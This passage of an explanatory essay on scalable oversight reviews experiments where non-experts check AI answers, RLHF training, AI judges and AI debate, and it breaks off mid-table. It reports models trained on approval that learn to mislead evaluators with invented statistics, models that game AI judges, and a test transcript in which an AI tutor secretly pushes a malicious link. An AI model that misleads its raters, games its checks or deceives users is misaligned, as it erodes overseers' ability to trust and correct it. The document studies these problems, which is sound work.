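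This difference may explain why participants' confidence matched their accuracy less closely with the model on the exam questions, but more closely on the story questions. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 6 points to 12. On the story questions, the gap fell from 17 points to 7.

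On 84 exam questions, the pooled votes reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible and the participants knew too little to catch them.

The experiment was also easier than real oversight in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could find out which tactics worked. Someone supervising an AI that knows more than any expert would get no such feedback. The feedback doesn't seem to have helped participants much, though, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves.

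### How a pair can win without checking anything

Participants may not have needed to catch the model's mistakes to outscore it. Suppose someone knows the answers to 43 of 100 four-option exam questions and guesses on the other 57. They would guess about 14 of those correctly, for a total score of 57, which is what the participants scored alone. If they instead took the model's answers on those 57 questions, and the model was right on 57% of them, they would get about 33 right and score 76, almost exactly what the participants scored with the model.

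This assumes that people can tell when they know the answer, and that the model is as accurate on the questions they can't answer as on the rest. Neither assumption is quite true, so the close match is partly luck. Even so, a result like this is weak evidence that non-experts can judge a model's answers.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and reached a similar view. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Long conversations didn't necessarily cause the mistakes, because people presumably ask more about harder questions. But if cross-examination had been the main source of the gain, participants might have been expected to send more messages when they ended up right. On the story questions,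 conversation length made no difference.

It is sensible for users to answer the questions they can and defer to an AI on the rest. But the gain over relying on the AI alone shrinks as models correctly answer more of the questions users can answer themselves, and it disappears once models correctly answer all of them. The rheumatologist who asks about heart failure is already close to that point.

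### What a skilled outsider can find online

Unlike the participants in the exam group, the rheumatologist can search the literature. GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions released in 2023, shows that searching may not help much. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions to be hard to answer by searching.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the scores. Highly skilled non-experts, who had unrestricted use of the web and spent more than 30 minutes on the average question, got 34% right. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. (AI models have since passed the experts.)

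Random guessing would score 25%, so a score of 34% suggests that people worked out about 12 answers in 100 and guessed the rest. By the same calculation, the experts worked out more than 50 in 100. Both groups could in principle read the same papers, but the outsiders usually couldn't tell what followed from them.

The rheumatologist should do better than this on an ordinary question about a drug, because ordinary questions aren't designed to be hard to answer with a search engine. A doctor reading about another branch of medicine also has more relevant knowledge than a physicist reading about organic chemistry. The non-experts had to find an answer from scratch, while an AI's answer gives the reader specific claims to look up, which might make checking an answer easier than finding one.

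### Checking an answer after seeing it

Recchia and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. An older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, was right on three of each person's four questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. They recorded a first answer, questioned the model, then answered again. The instructions recommended the tactics that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants.

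Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model, which would have scored 75% by itself. People with the model did slightly but significantly worse than the model alone, although the researchers had expected them to do better.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants noticed contradictions in its replies or worked out the answer from several of them. So some people did oversee the model successfully. But the participants' overall score implies that they also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 correct answers, so they lost more correct answers than they gained.

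On questions with two options, a checker improves on a model that is right 75% of the time only if the share of its wrong answers they correct is more than three times the share of its right answers they reject. These participants corrected 38% of the wrong answers and rejected about 18% of the right ones, a ratio of about two to one, so they did not improve on the model. Checkers have to be more discerning as the model gets better. If it were right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to be more than 19 to one.

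Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a simple method related to debate between AIs. This didn't clearly improve their overall accuracy, which was 73%, compared with 69% for the others. In an unplanned analysis, however, they did better on the questions the model got wrong. Reading both sides also made them less likely to move towards the model's answer in general.

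The second experiment allowed much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 questions from the same four fields over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a question about how to say "cry" in Lojban, the list included looking up the two words that distinguished the options.

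Participants with a list of suggestions to guide their research got 73% right, and those without one got 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, participants were no more accurate than if they had copied every answer from GPT-4. The lists may not have been a fair test of guided research, because specialists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller in those cases. This happened even in the second wave, when they earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. An AI's answer usually contains several claims, and each true claim can seem to support the conclusion, even if the mistake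 is elsewhere. A rheumatologist who confirms that all twelve cited papers exist may feel reassured in the same way.

### Doing the research first

A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing an AI's answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The researchers didn't assign people to this group at random, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests non-experts can learn a good deal from 20 minutes of searching.

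Suppose a person researching alone is right 73% of the time, an AI is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On questions with two options, they would agree about 62% of the time, and 89% of the answers they agreed on would be right. When they disagreed, choosing between them would be little better than tossing a coin. Combining their answers would therefore barely raise overall accuracy, but the disagreements would show the person which questions to take to a specialist.

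The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because some questions are hard for everyone, so the real figure would be below 89%. It would probably fall further if the person read the AI's answer first, because reading it might lead them to agree. The experiments in which doctors formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's had mixed results, but they mostly measured overall accuracy, which would miss this benefit. Recchia and colleagues had no group that did the research before seeing the AI's answer, so their study can't show how much the order matters.

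### Showing two answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on a wider range of tasks, including science questions, web research, long stories, and transcripts in which participants judged whether an AI was behaving suspiciously. The 420 participants who worked without the researchers' assistance were individually right 43.5% of the time, and the model 68.9%. On the hardest GPQA questions, participants scored 38% and the model 68%, although participants could use the web and other AI tools.

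The majority of participants was right and the model wrong on only 9% of the questions. Always choosing whichever was right would have raised accuracy to 78%. Xu and colleagues tried choosing by how confident each was, and gained only 0.4 points over the model alone. The model was often confident on the questions that only people got right. On the transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at predicting whether its judgments were right.

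The researchers then tested two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. Some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For others, the model divided the question into smaller ones, answered them, and asked for help with those it was unsure of. It then combined the answers into a final one.

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
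|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two leading answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. Overall, participants who saw two answers scored 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7% on these questions.

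Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues see this as overreliance, which is reasonable, though the evidence is less firm than it looks. The two gains differ by about 12 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so the true difference may be smaller.

"Wrong" here means that the model's most frequent answer was wrong, so its second suggestion could still be right. On some questions where the second suggestion was right, participants seemed to fix on the first and discount the second. In Recchia's first experiment, by contrast, there were only two options, so one of the two arguments was always for the right answer. This may be why reading both sides helped there when the model was wrong. Someone who asks an AI for its two best summaries of a literature can't be sure that either is right,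 because both may leave out the same trial.

The suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to verify, for example by pointing to the relevant part of a long story. They could do harm on tedious questions, where participants used them as a shortcut instead of working carefully.

### Splitting a question into parts

Dividing a question into parts didn't produce the same pattern of reliance, but it didn't raise participants' accuracy much either. Xu and colleagues suggest this method carries less risk of overreliance because people answer the parts without seeing the model's answers. But the interface they describe showed the model's proposed answer to each part, so this explanation is doubtful.

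The results varied greatly by type of question, though there were only a few questions of each type. On web research questions that required several separate facts, the majority was right on 11 of 20 with splitting and 9 of 20 without. Splitting also raised the score on questions about long stories from 6 of 16 to 10. But the model answered nearly all the parts of those questions itself and did equally well alone, so the participants probably contributed little. On GPQA, splitting lowered the score from 6 of 12 to 1. Those questions required people to consider several technical constraints together, which the parts didn't capture.

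Splitting failed completely on the transcripts. In one, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. The model split this task into ten questions about gardening, the subject of the conversation, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so participants could have answered all ten correctly without getting closer to the right judgment.

Here the model divided up the question, which determined what the checker would look at. Checking a summary claim by claim has the same weakness, because the checker looks only at the claims in the summary and can miss a trial it leaves out.

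Splitting seems to work better for finding out what people want. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had a model turn the design of a website into a series of small choices, and users could also answer that they didn't know or didn't care. The researchers mostly used another AI to play the users. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting specification met 55% of the user's requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation and 46% from a coding tool that asked no questions. But users are the authority on what they want from a website, whereas answering smaller questions about heart-failure trials doesn't make the rheumatologist an authority on their results.

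### Questions without an answer key

All these experiments depend on someone knowing the right answer. A specialist is the obvious person to score a claim about a whole body of research, but even a cardiologist hasn't read every heart-failure trial. If the cardiologist and the AI have both overlooked the same trial, the experiment could count a wrong answer as right. A systematic review would be a better standard, but another team might weigh the same trials differently.

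Researchers often deal with disagreement among experts by removing the questions that cause it. The hardest subset of GPQA, for example, includes only questions that both expert testers answered correctly. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it leaves out disputed questions, which may be the ones a doctor most wants help with.

On disputed questions, researchers could instead compare the non-experts with several experts. Suppose two cardiologists agree with each other on 70 of 100 questions, and rheumatologists using an AI agree with each of them on 70 as well. That would be an impressive result, but the comparison would only measure concordance, as the Watson studies did, and couldn't show who was right.

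Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking specialists only to rule out answers they know are wrong. A cardiologist may not know which of four treatments is best for a patient with heart failure and a rare joint disease, but may be sure that one is dangerous for the heart.

Knowing that one option is wrong on each question can be enough to estimate an AI's accuracy. Suppose specialists rule out one wrong option, chosen at random, on each of 300 questions with four options, and the AI chooses the ruled-out option 20 times. Since each question has three wrong options, the AI has probably given about 60 wrong answers, which makes it right about 80% of the time. In practice, specialists will tend to rule out the most obviously wrong option, which the AI is also likely to avoid,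 so the estimate will probably be too high. This method also requires a fixed list of options, which a summary of the research doesn't have.

Sandwiching also can't show that a method will keep working once a model knows more than the experts. Many of the successful participants in Recchia's first experiment caught the model contradicting itself. A model that held a consistent false belief, or was good at deceiving people, would contradict itself less often.

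Researchers could test claims about a literature more realistically by using systematic reviews that are finished but not yet published, so that the AI can't copy them. Rheumatologists would question an AI about the topic of each review, then write down what they thought the trials showed and how sure they were. The people who wrote each review would score the rheumatologists' answers and note any important trials that the AI had left out. They may have missed some trials too, but they would at least have searched systematically.

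## What happens when approval by non-experts becomes the training signal

In the sandwiching experiments, non-experts judged an already trained model. Developers also use people's judgments to train models. The best-known way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters' mistakes can therefore shape the answers that later users receive.

### How ratings shape answers

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, which doesn't by itself make its answers useful. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the next stage, in which people rank several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these rankings so that it can score new answers. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher. Some newer methods skip the reward model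 and train directly on the rankings, but they depend on the raters just as much.

If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the usual reward model predicts that raters will prefer it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). That probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when the lead is one point. The formula has no term for truth, so whether an answer is true affects its score only to the extent that raters recognised it.

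Suppose raters choose a right answer over a wrong one 90% of the time on everyday questions. Suppose also that they can't tell which answer is right on heart-failure trials, but choose the better-organised one 70% of the time. Training will then make the model's everyday answers more accurate and its heart-failure answers better organised. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters also penalise answers that admit uncertainty. If so, raters would tend to prefer a summary that confidently picks a side, even the wrong one, over a summary that reports that the trials conflict.

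### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled test with human evaluators of what happens when models are trained on non-experts' approval. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers.

The reading task used long passages from QuALITY, the question set Bowman's participants had also worked on. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a short program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

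Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. They rated their confidence that each output was right, and any rating above 50% counted as approval.

For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar reading answers, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI systems. There weren't enough human ratings of programs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot had shown that evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

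| | Reading, task-specific ratings | Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. With the Chatbot Arena ratings, correctness fell by 1.8 points. Approval of wrong outputs rose by 24.1 points on the reading task with task-specific ratings and by 18.3 points on the programming task. The researchers calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

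Carelessness doesn't explain it either. Evaluators on the reading task used the full three minutes for both versions. Those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Before training, the model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when it argued for wrong answers, which revealed the errors. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence looked relevant. One wrong answer about academic publishing included made-up statistics, and the evaluator explained that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model's wrong programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to depend on their own few tests, which the programs often passed.

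### How much an approval was worth

These rates, combined with the share of all outputs that were right, give an estimate of how often an approved output was right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's critique of the study, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, puts that share at about 52% for reading before training and 50% after, and at about 35% for programs before training.

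Of 100 programs before training, about 35 were correct and 65 were wrong. Evaluators approved 29.6% of the wrong ones, or 19. They made about 31 mistakes in all, so the other 12 must have been correct programs that they rejected. They therefore approved 42 programs, of which 23, or 54%, were correct. If 35 programs were still correct after training, evaluators approved about 31 wrong ones and 20 correct ones, so only 40% of the approved programs were correct.

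| | Approved outputs that were right, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 59% | 42% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | 60% | 51% |
| Programming | 54% | 40% |

These estimates are rough, partly because the approval rates for wrong outputs come from only some of the questions, but the drop is large in every case. Before training, an evaluator's approval raised the chance that a program was right from 35% to 54%. After training, approval raised that chance only to 40%. With the task-specific ratings, an approved reading answer was less likely to be right than one picked at random.

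The same evaluators would look more successful with a more accurate model. Before training, they approved correct programs about 2.2 times as often as incorrect ones, and after training about 1.2 times as often. If an AI is right 90% of the time, the answers approved by someone with a ratio of 2.2 will be right 95% of the time, compared with only 92% for someone with a ratio of 1.2. Nearly everything the second person approves is right because the AI is usually right, and their judgment adds very little.

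### Problems with the study

Chandna and colleagues found serious faults in the reading half. During training, the software cut each passage to its first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passage, so they had no good way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

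When the critics repeated the training with a newer model, the Chatbot Arena ratings and the whole passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators or test the other two setups.

In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, the original team said it had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who can't check a long text in limited time. The critics object that the paper never mentioned this and presented its method as standard practice. They are right that the reading results don't show what RLHF usually does. But the results are still relevant to non-expert judges, because a reward model without the passage is similar to a rater who hasn't read the twelve trials behind a medical summary. It isn't clear how relevant they are, because the critics restored the text to the model and the reward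 model together, and so didn't test the usual situation with a medical summary, in which the model has read everything and the rater has read nothing.

The programming result holds up better. About 30% of the problem descriptions were also cut off during training, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if flaws like this explained most of the effect. However, the result depends on only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more mistakes after the model was trained, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

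Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, using the known answers. The models' outputs were then correct more often, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than under the flawed rewards. This supports their view that the problem lies in what the training rewards.

The evaluators would probably have caught more errors with more than three minutes, but raters often spend less. Wen and colleagues note that companies often use feedback from anonymous users who spend about a minute on it. The specialists who compared OpenEvidence's answers with other tools' typically took two minutes per pair, and a doctor with a patient waiting may have even less time.

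The models were also small and are now outdated. A stronger model can more often win approval by being right, so the effect should be weaker on questions it can answer. But when it can't answer correctly, it may write a more convincing wrong answer than these models could.

Another limitation is that the evaluators were hired raters, not professionals. A cardiologist judging answers about heart failure would do better, but the rheumatologist might not. The researchers had removed ten of the original 45 reading evaluators, mainly for low accuracy or for agreeing blindly with the model. The evaluators could also read the passage, while the rheumatologist has only the summary.

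Developers can hire experts as raters, but outsiders would still need to know how reliable their ratings are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which did not report how often their raters agreed with each other.

### Training against AI judges

Developers also use AI judges to score answers during training, which is much cheaper than paying people. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested how well this works by training two small models on school mathematics problems, with eight AI judges in 12 model-judge pairings. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer.

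The judges accepted more answers by the end of training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this. But accuracy on new problems, averaged over repeated runs, never rose by more than four points in any pairing. In one pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 25%. So at most 58% of the accepted answers were right before training, and at most 27% afterwards.

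Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but most judges still accepted many, even though they were larger than the models they assessed. One of the strongest accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded correct answers rather than the judges' approval, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller model showed no clear gain, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve.

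*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a model trained without an opponent learned to sway its judge. This finding is one reason for interest in debate between AIs.

Using several AI judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), when one judge rejected a right answer, most of the other judges also rejected it in 61–88% of cases, compared with 16–36% when the first judge accepted it. Models trained on a judge's verdicts also refused more often on the kinds of question where that judge accepted the fewest answers. A reader might take such a refusal as a sign that the research is unclear, when it partly reflects the judge's tendency to reject answers to such questions.

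Ordinary users can have a similar effect if developers treat their approval as a sign of success. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that tired users approve fluent answers quickly, and that training on those approvals would favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The rater then becomes "the exploitable part of the reward channel". They present no experiment that tests this prediction.

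### What polish is still worth

According to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), raters tend to prefer well-organised writing, and models trained with RLHF use more headings, lists and bold type than the same models without it. This makes good organisation less useful as a sign of quality.

Suppose 80% of careful human summaries are well organised, and 40% of careless ones. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a summary is careful should move to 67% on seeing that it is well organised. If training makes 98% of an AI's right summaries well organised, and 97% of its wrong ones, a reader who starts out 50% confident that a summary is right should stay at about 50% on seeing that it is well organised.

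The same applies to apparent thoroughness. A long answer with many references, a paragraph on limitations and a measured tone used to suggest that somebody had done careful work. If raters reward these features without checking the work itself, training will produce them whether or not the summary is sound. The rheumatologist is particularly vulnerable, because someone who can't judge the trials is likely to be impressed by the same features as raters who couldn't.

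Popularity has the same weakness. Wen and colleagues point out that companies use public ratings both to train their models and to advertise them. A high ranking may therefore partly measure how convincing the model's mistakes are.

### How often models guess

Raters who can't recognise a wrong answer can't penalise a model for guessing wrong. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing a fact correctly. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance scores zero, guessing earns 0.3 points on average. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, guessing loses 0.4 points on average, so the model does better by admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, makes the same argument about benchmarks that don't penalise wrong answers.

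The firm's own test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), does penalise them. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. One result is what the firm calls the hallucination rate. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

The rates below come from the firm's October 2026 article on Gemini 4 Carbon and its November article on GPT-6.2 Astra. The last column shows what share of each model's answers would be right if all four models could correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The figure of 60 is invented.

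| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know | Answers that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 97% |

With the same knowledge, one model would get more than a quarter of its answers wrong and another about one in forty. A user could not see this difference in the writing. The figures don't show how much of the difference comes from human ratings, since companies' training methods differ in many other ways.

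A model can have a low rate without knowing much. One that declined every question would score 0% but be useless. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 1%.

The rates also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Two months later, the rate was 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

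The test's questions are about single facts, so it only partly shows how a model summarises research. A model that rarely guesses is less likely to make up a trial's result. But it could still leave out a trial that its search didn't find, because nothing would prompt it to say "I don't know".

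## Debate: two AIs arguing before a judge who lacks the expertise

When an AI's summary leaves out a trial, a second AI might point this out if developers rewarded it for finding fault with the first one's answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AIs this way, in pairs that argue for different answers to a question. The judge, a person who may know far less than either AI, decides which one wins. Like Goldman's novice, and unlike the rheumatologist, the judge hears from two experts who disagree.

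### How a debate works

Both AIs see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them "said the most useful true thing". One can win only if the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AIs debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the judge had decided before hearing Bob's reply, they would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

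Alice and Bob follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything that matters about a vacation, so a debate can be short even when the whole case for an answer would be enormous. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two professionals play on from it and see who wins.

The same idea could let a judge check a count of papers without reading them all. Suppose an AI claims that 620 of 1,000 papers on a drug report a benefit, when the true number is 600. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the first 500 papers and the last 500. If the two counts add up to 620, at least one must be wrong, so the opponent picks a wrong one and asks the AI to split it again. After ten rounds they reach a single paper, the only one the judge has to read. Irving and colleagues make this argument about counting prime numbers. They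 also prove that if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but that may take an enormous amount of time.

"AI Safety via Debate" says that real debates will work only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," and treats this as a claim to test. It is plausible for some statements about research. If an AI asserts that no trial found an effect on deaths, its opponent can refute it by naming one that did. The claim is less plausible when a summary misleads through emphasis, because the opponent then has to persuade the judge that one trial deserves more attention than another.

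Long arguments cause a different problem, which Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) explains that a debater defending a wrong answer can build a long, complicated argument that its opponent can't rebut simply. For instance, an AI might defend a wrong estimate of a drug's effect with thirty steps of statistics. The opponent could be sure the estimate is wrong but unable to show the judge which step fails.

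Judges also need evidence that neither side can fake. Two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. In a debate about research, an AI could answer any objection by inventing a study, so the judge would need a way to check that each quoted passage comes from a real paper.

### One adviser and no opponent

To find out whether the opponent makes a difference, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The judge can question the adviser but hears nobody else, and the researchers make sure that the adviser's answer is wrong half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), who use the term in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can produce.

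A professional who reads one AI's summary is in nearly the same position as the judge in a consultancy, who hears one answer from one source and no objections. The main difference is that real AI tools are usually right much more than half the time. Accuracy in a consultancy experiment shows how well people can tell a right adviser from a wrong one, but because of this difference it doesn't predict how often a doctor will be right with a real tool.

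Experiments from 2022 to 2024 gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer questions about stories they had a little time to read. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges. Their debaters, mostly members of a university debate team, could reveal short passages that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after these debates and 74% after consultancy, but there was no difference when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In 2024 Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters and a hidden text, while Kenton and colleagues found no consistent benefit when there was no hidden text. So debate helped mainly when the debaters could show the judge parts of a hidden text.

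### Ten scientific topics

The papers are available to the rheumatologist but hard to judge, so hidden text is only part of the problem. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale supercomputers. They analysed 507 human judgments from five experiments.

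Participants first chose between two general statements about a topic, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. Roughly half chose the false statement. Participants then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After that, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

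One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned these flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the country funded exploratory research and concluded that the flights weren't viable. The AI defending the true statement cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

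The table compares two groups, the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again and the 80 who questioned a single adviser. The counts are calculated from the percentages Carro and colleagues report.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right answers abandoned | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
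| Right at the end | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The single adviser changed the minds of 43% of judges, compared with 25% for the debate, but it moved people away from the truth as often as towards it. Debate had the advantage that very few people gave up a right answer. The single adviser also raised confidence more, although fewer than half of the judges it advised ended up right.

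After the debate, 39 of the 92 judges were wrong, and only 44% of those who had started with the false general belief were right. With so few judges, the final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. The evidence that debate moved people towards the truth is firmer, because 19 of the 23 who changed their answer changed it for the better. The debate group also gained about 19 points more than the consultancy group, with a margin of error of about 17, although it had more room to improve because it started 10 points lower.

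The participants would have done much better by copying an AI's answer. Carro and colleagues gave the same questions to five commercial AI models, which chose the right statement about 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. Debate could still be useful, because it is meant for questions where nobody can simply trust the AI. But a debate presents both answers as serious candidates even when the AI would have been 95% sure of one of them. A doctor who assumed the two answers were always equally likely would ignore useful information about which one the AI would have given without a debate.

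### Groups of judges and AI judges

After the experiments, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three to see whether groups do better. When they weighted each person's vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. This was the best human result in the study, but 25 of the 72 groups were still wrong. A simple majority vote was right in 62.5% of groups.

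If three people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 65% of the time. The groups' advantage over single judges was therefore about what one would expect from voting alone. Some participants also discussed the debate with each other in a chat room, but this hardly changed their accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after.

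The AI judges gained little from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, and Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models already knew most of these answers. That doesn't explain Gemma's large drop, but a very weak judge may be easy to mislead.

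The researchers also let panels of AI judges deliberate. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, while the reverse was true in panels that mixed models. Deliberation raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%. A rheumatologist who asks several AIs to weigh an argument should therefore choose different models, though the mixed panels also had varied invented backgrounds, which may account for some of the gain.

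The study has two limits that matter for professionals. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources, but no specialists checked them. Each question also paired one true statement with one false one, but a summary of twelve trials can be partly right, and both sides of a debate about it can be wrong.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran a similar experiment on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether specific factual claims were true, such as claims about how well different kinds of mask work. GPT-4o argued one side or both and could cite scientific sources, and participants could ask it questions.

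Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the 448 consultancy sessions. People with mainstream views benefited most from debate, finishing at 71% after debate and 56% after consultancy. Sceptics improved with either format, and the difference between their results in the two formats could easily be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues also divided the sessions by how confident participants were at the start.

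| Initial confidence | Right answers abandoned, debate | Right answers abandoned, consultancy | Wrong answers corrected, debate | Wrong answers corrected, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
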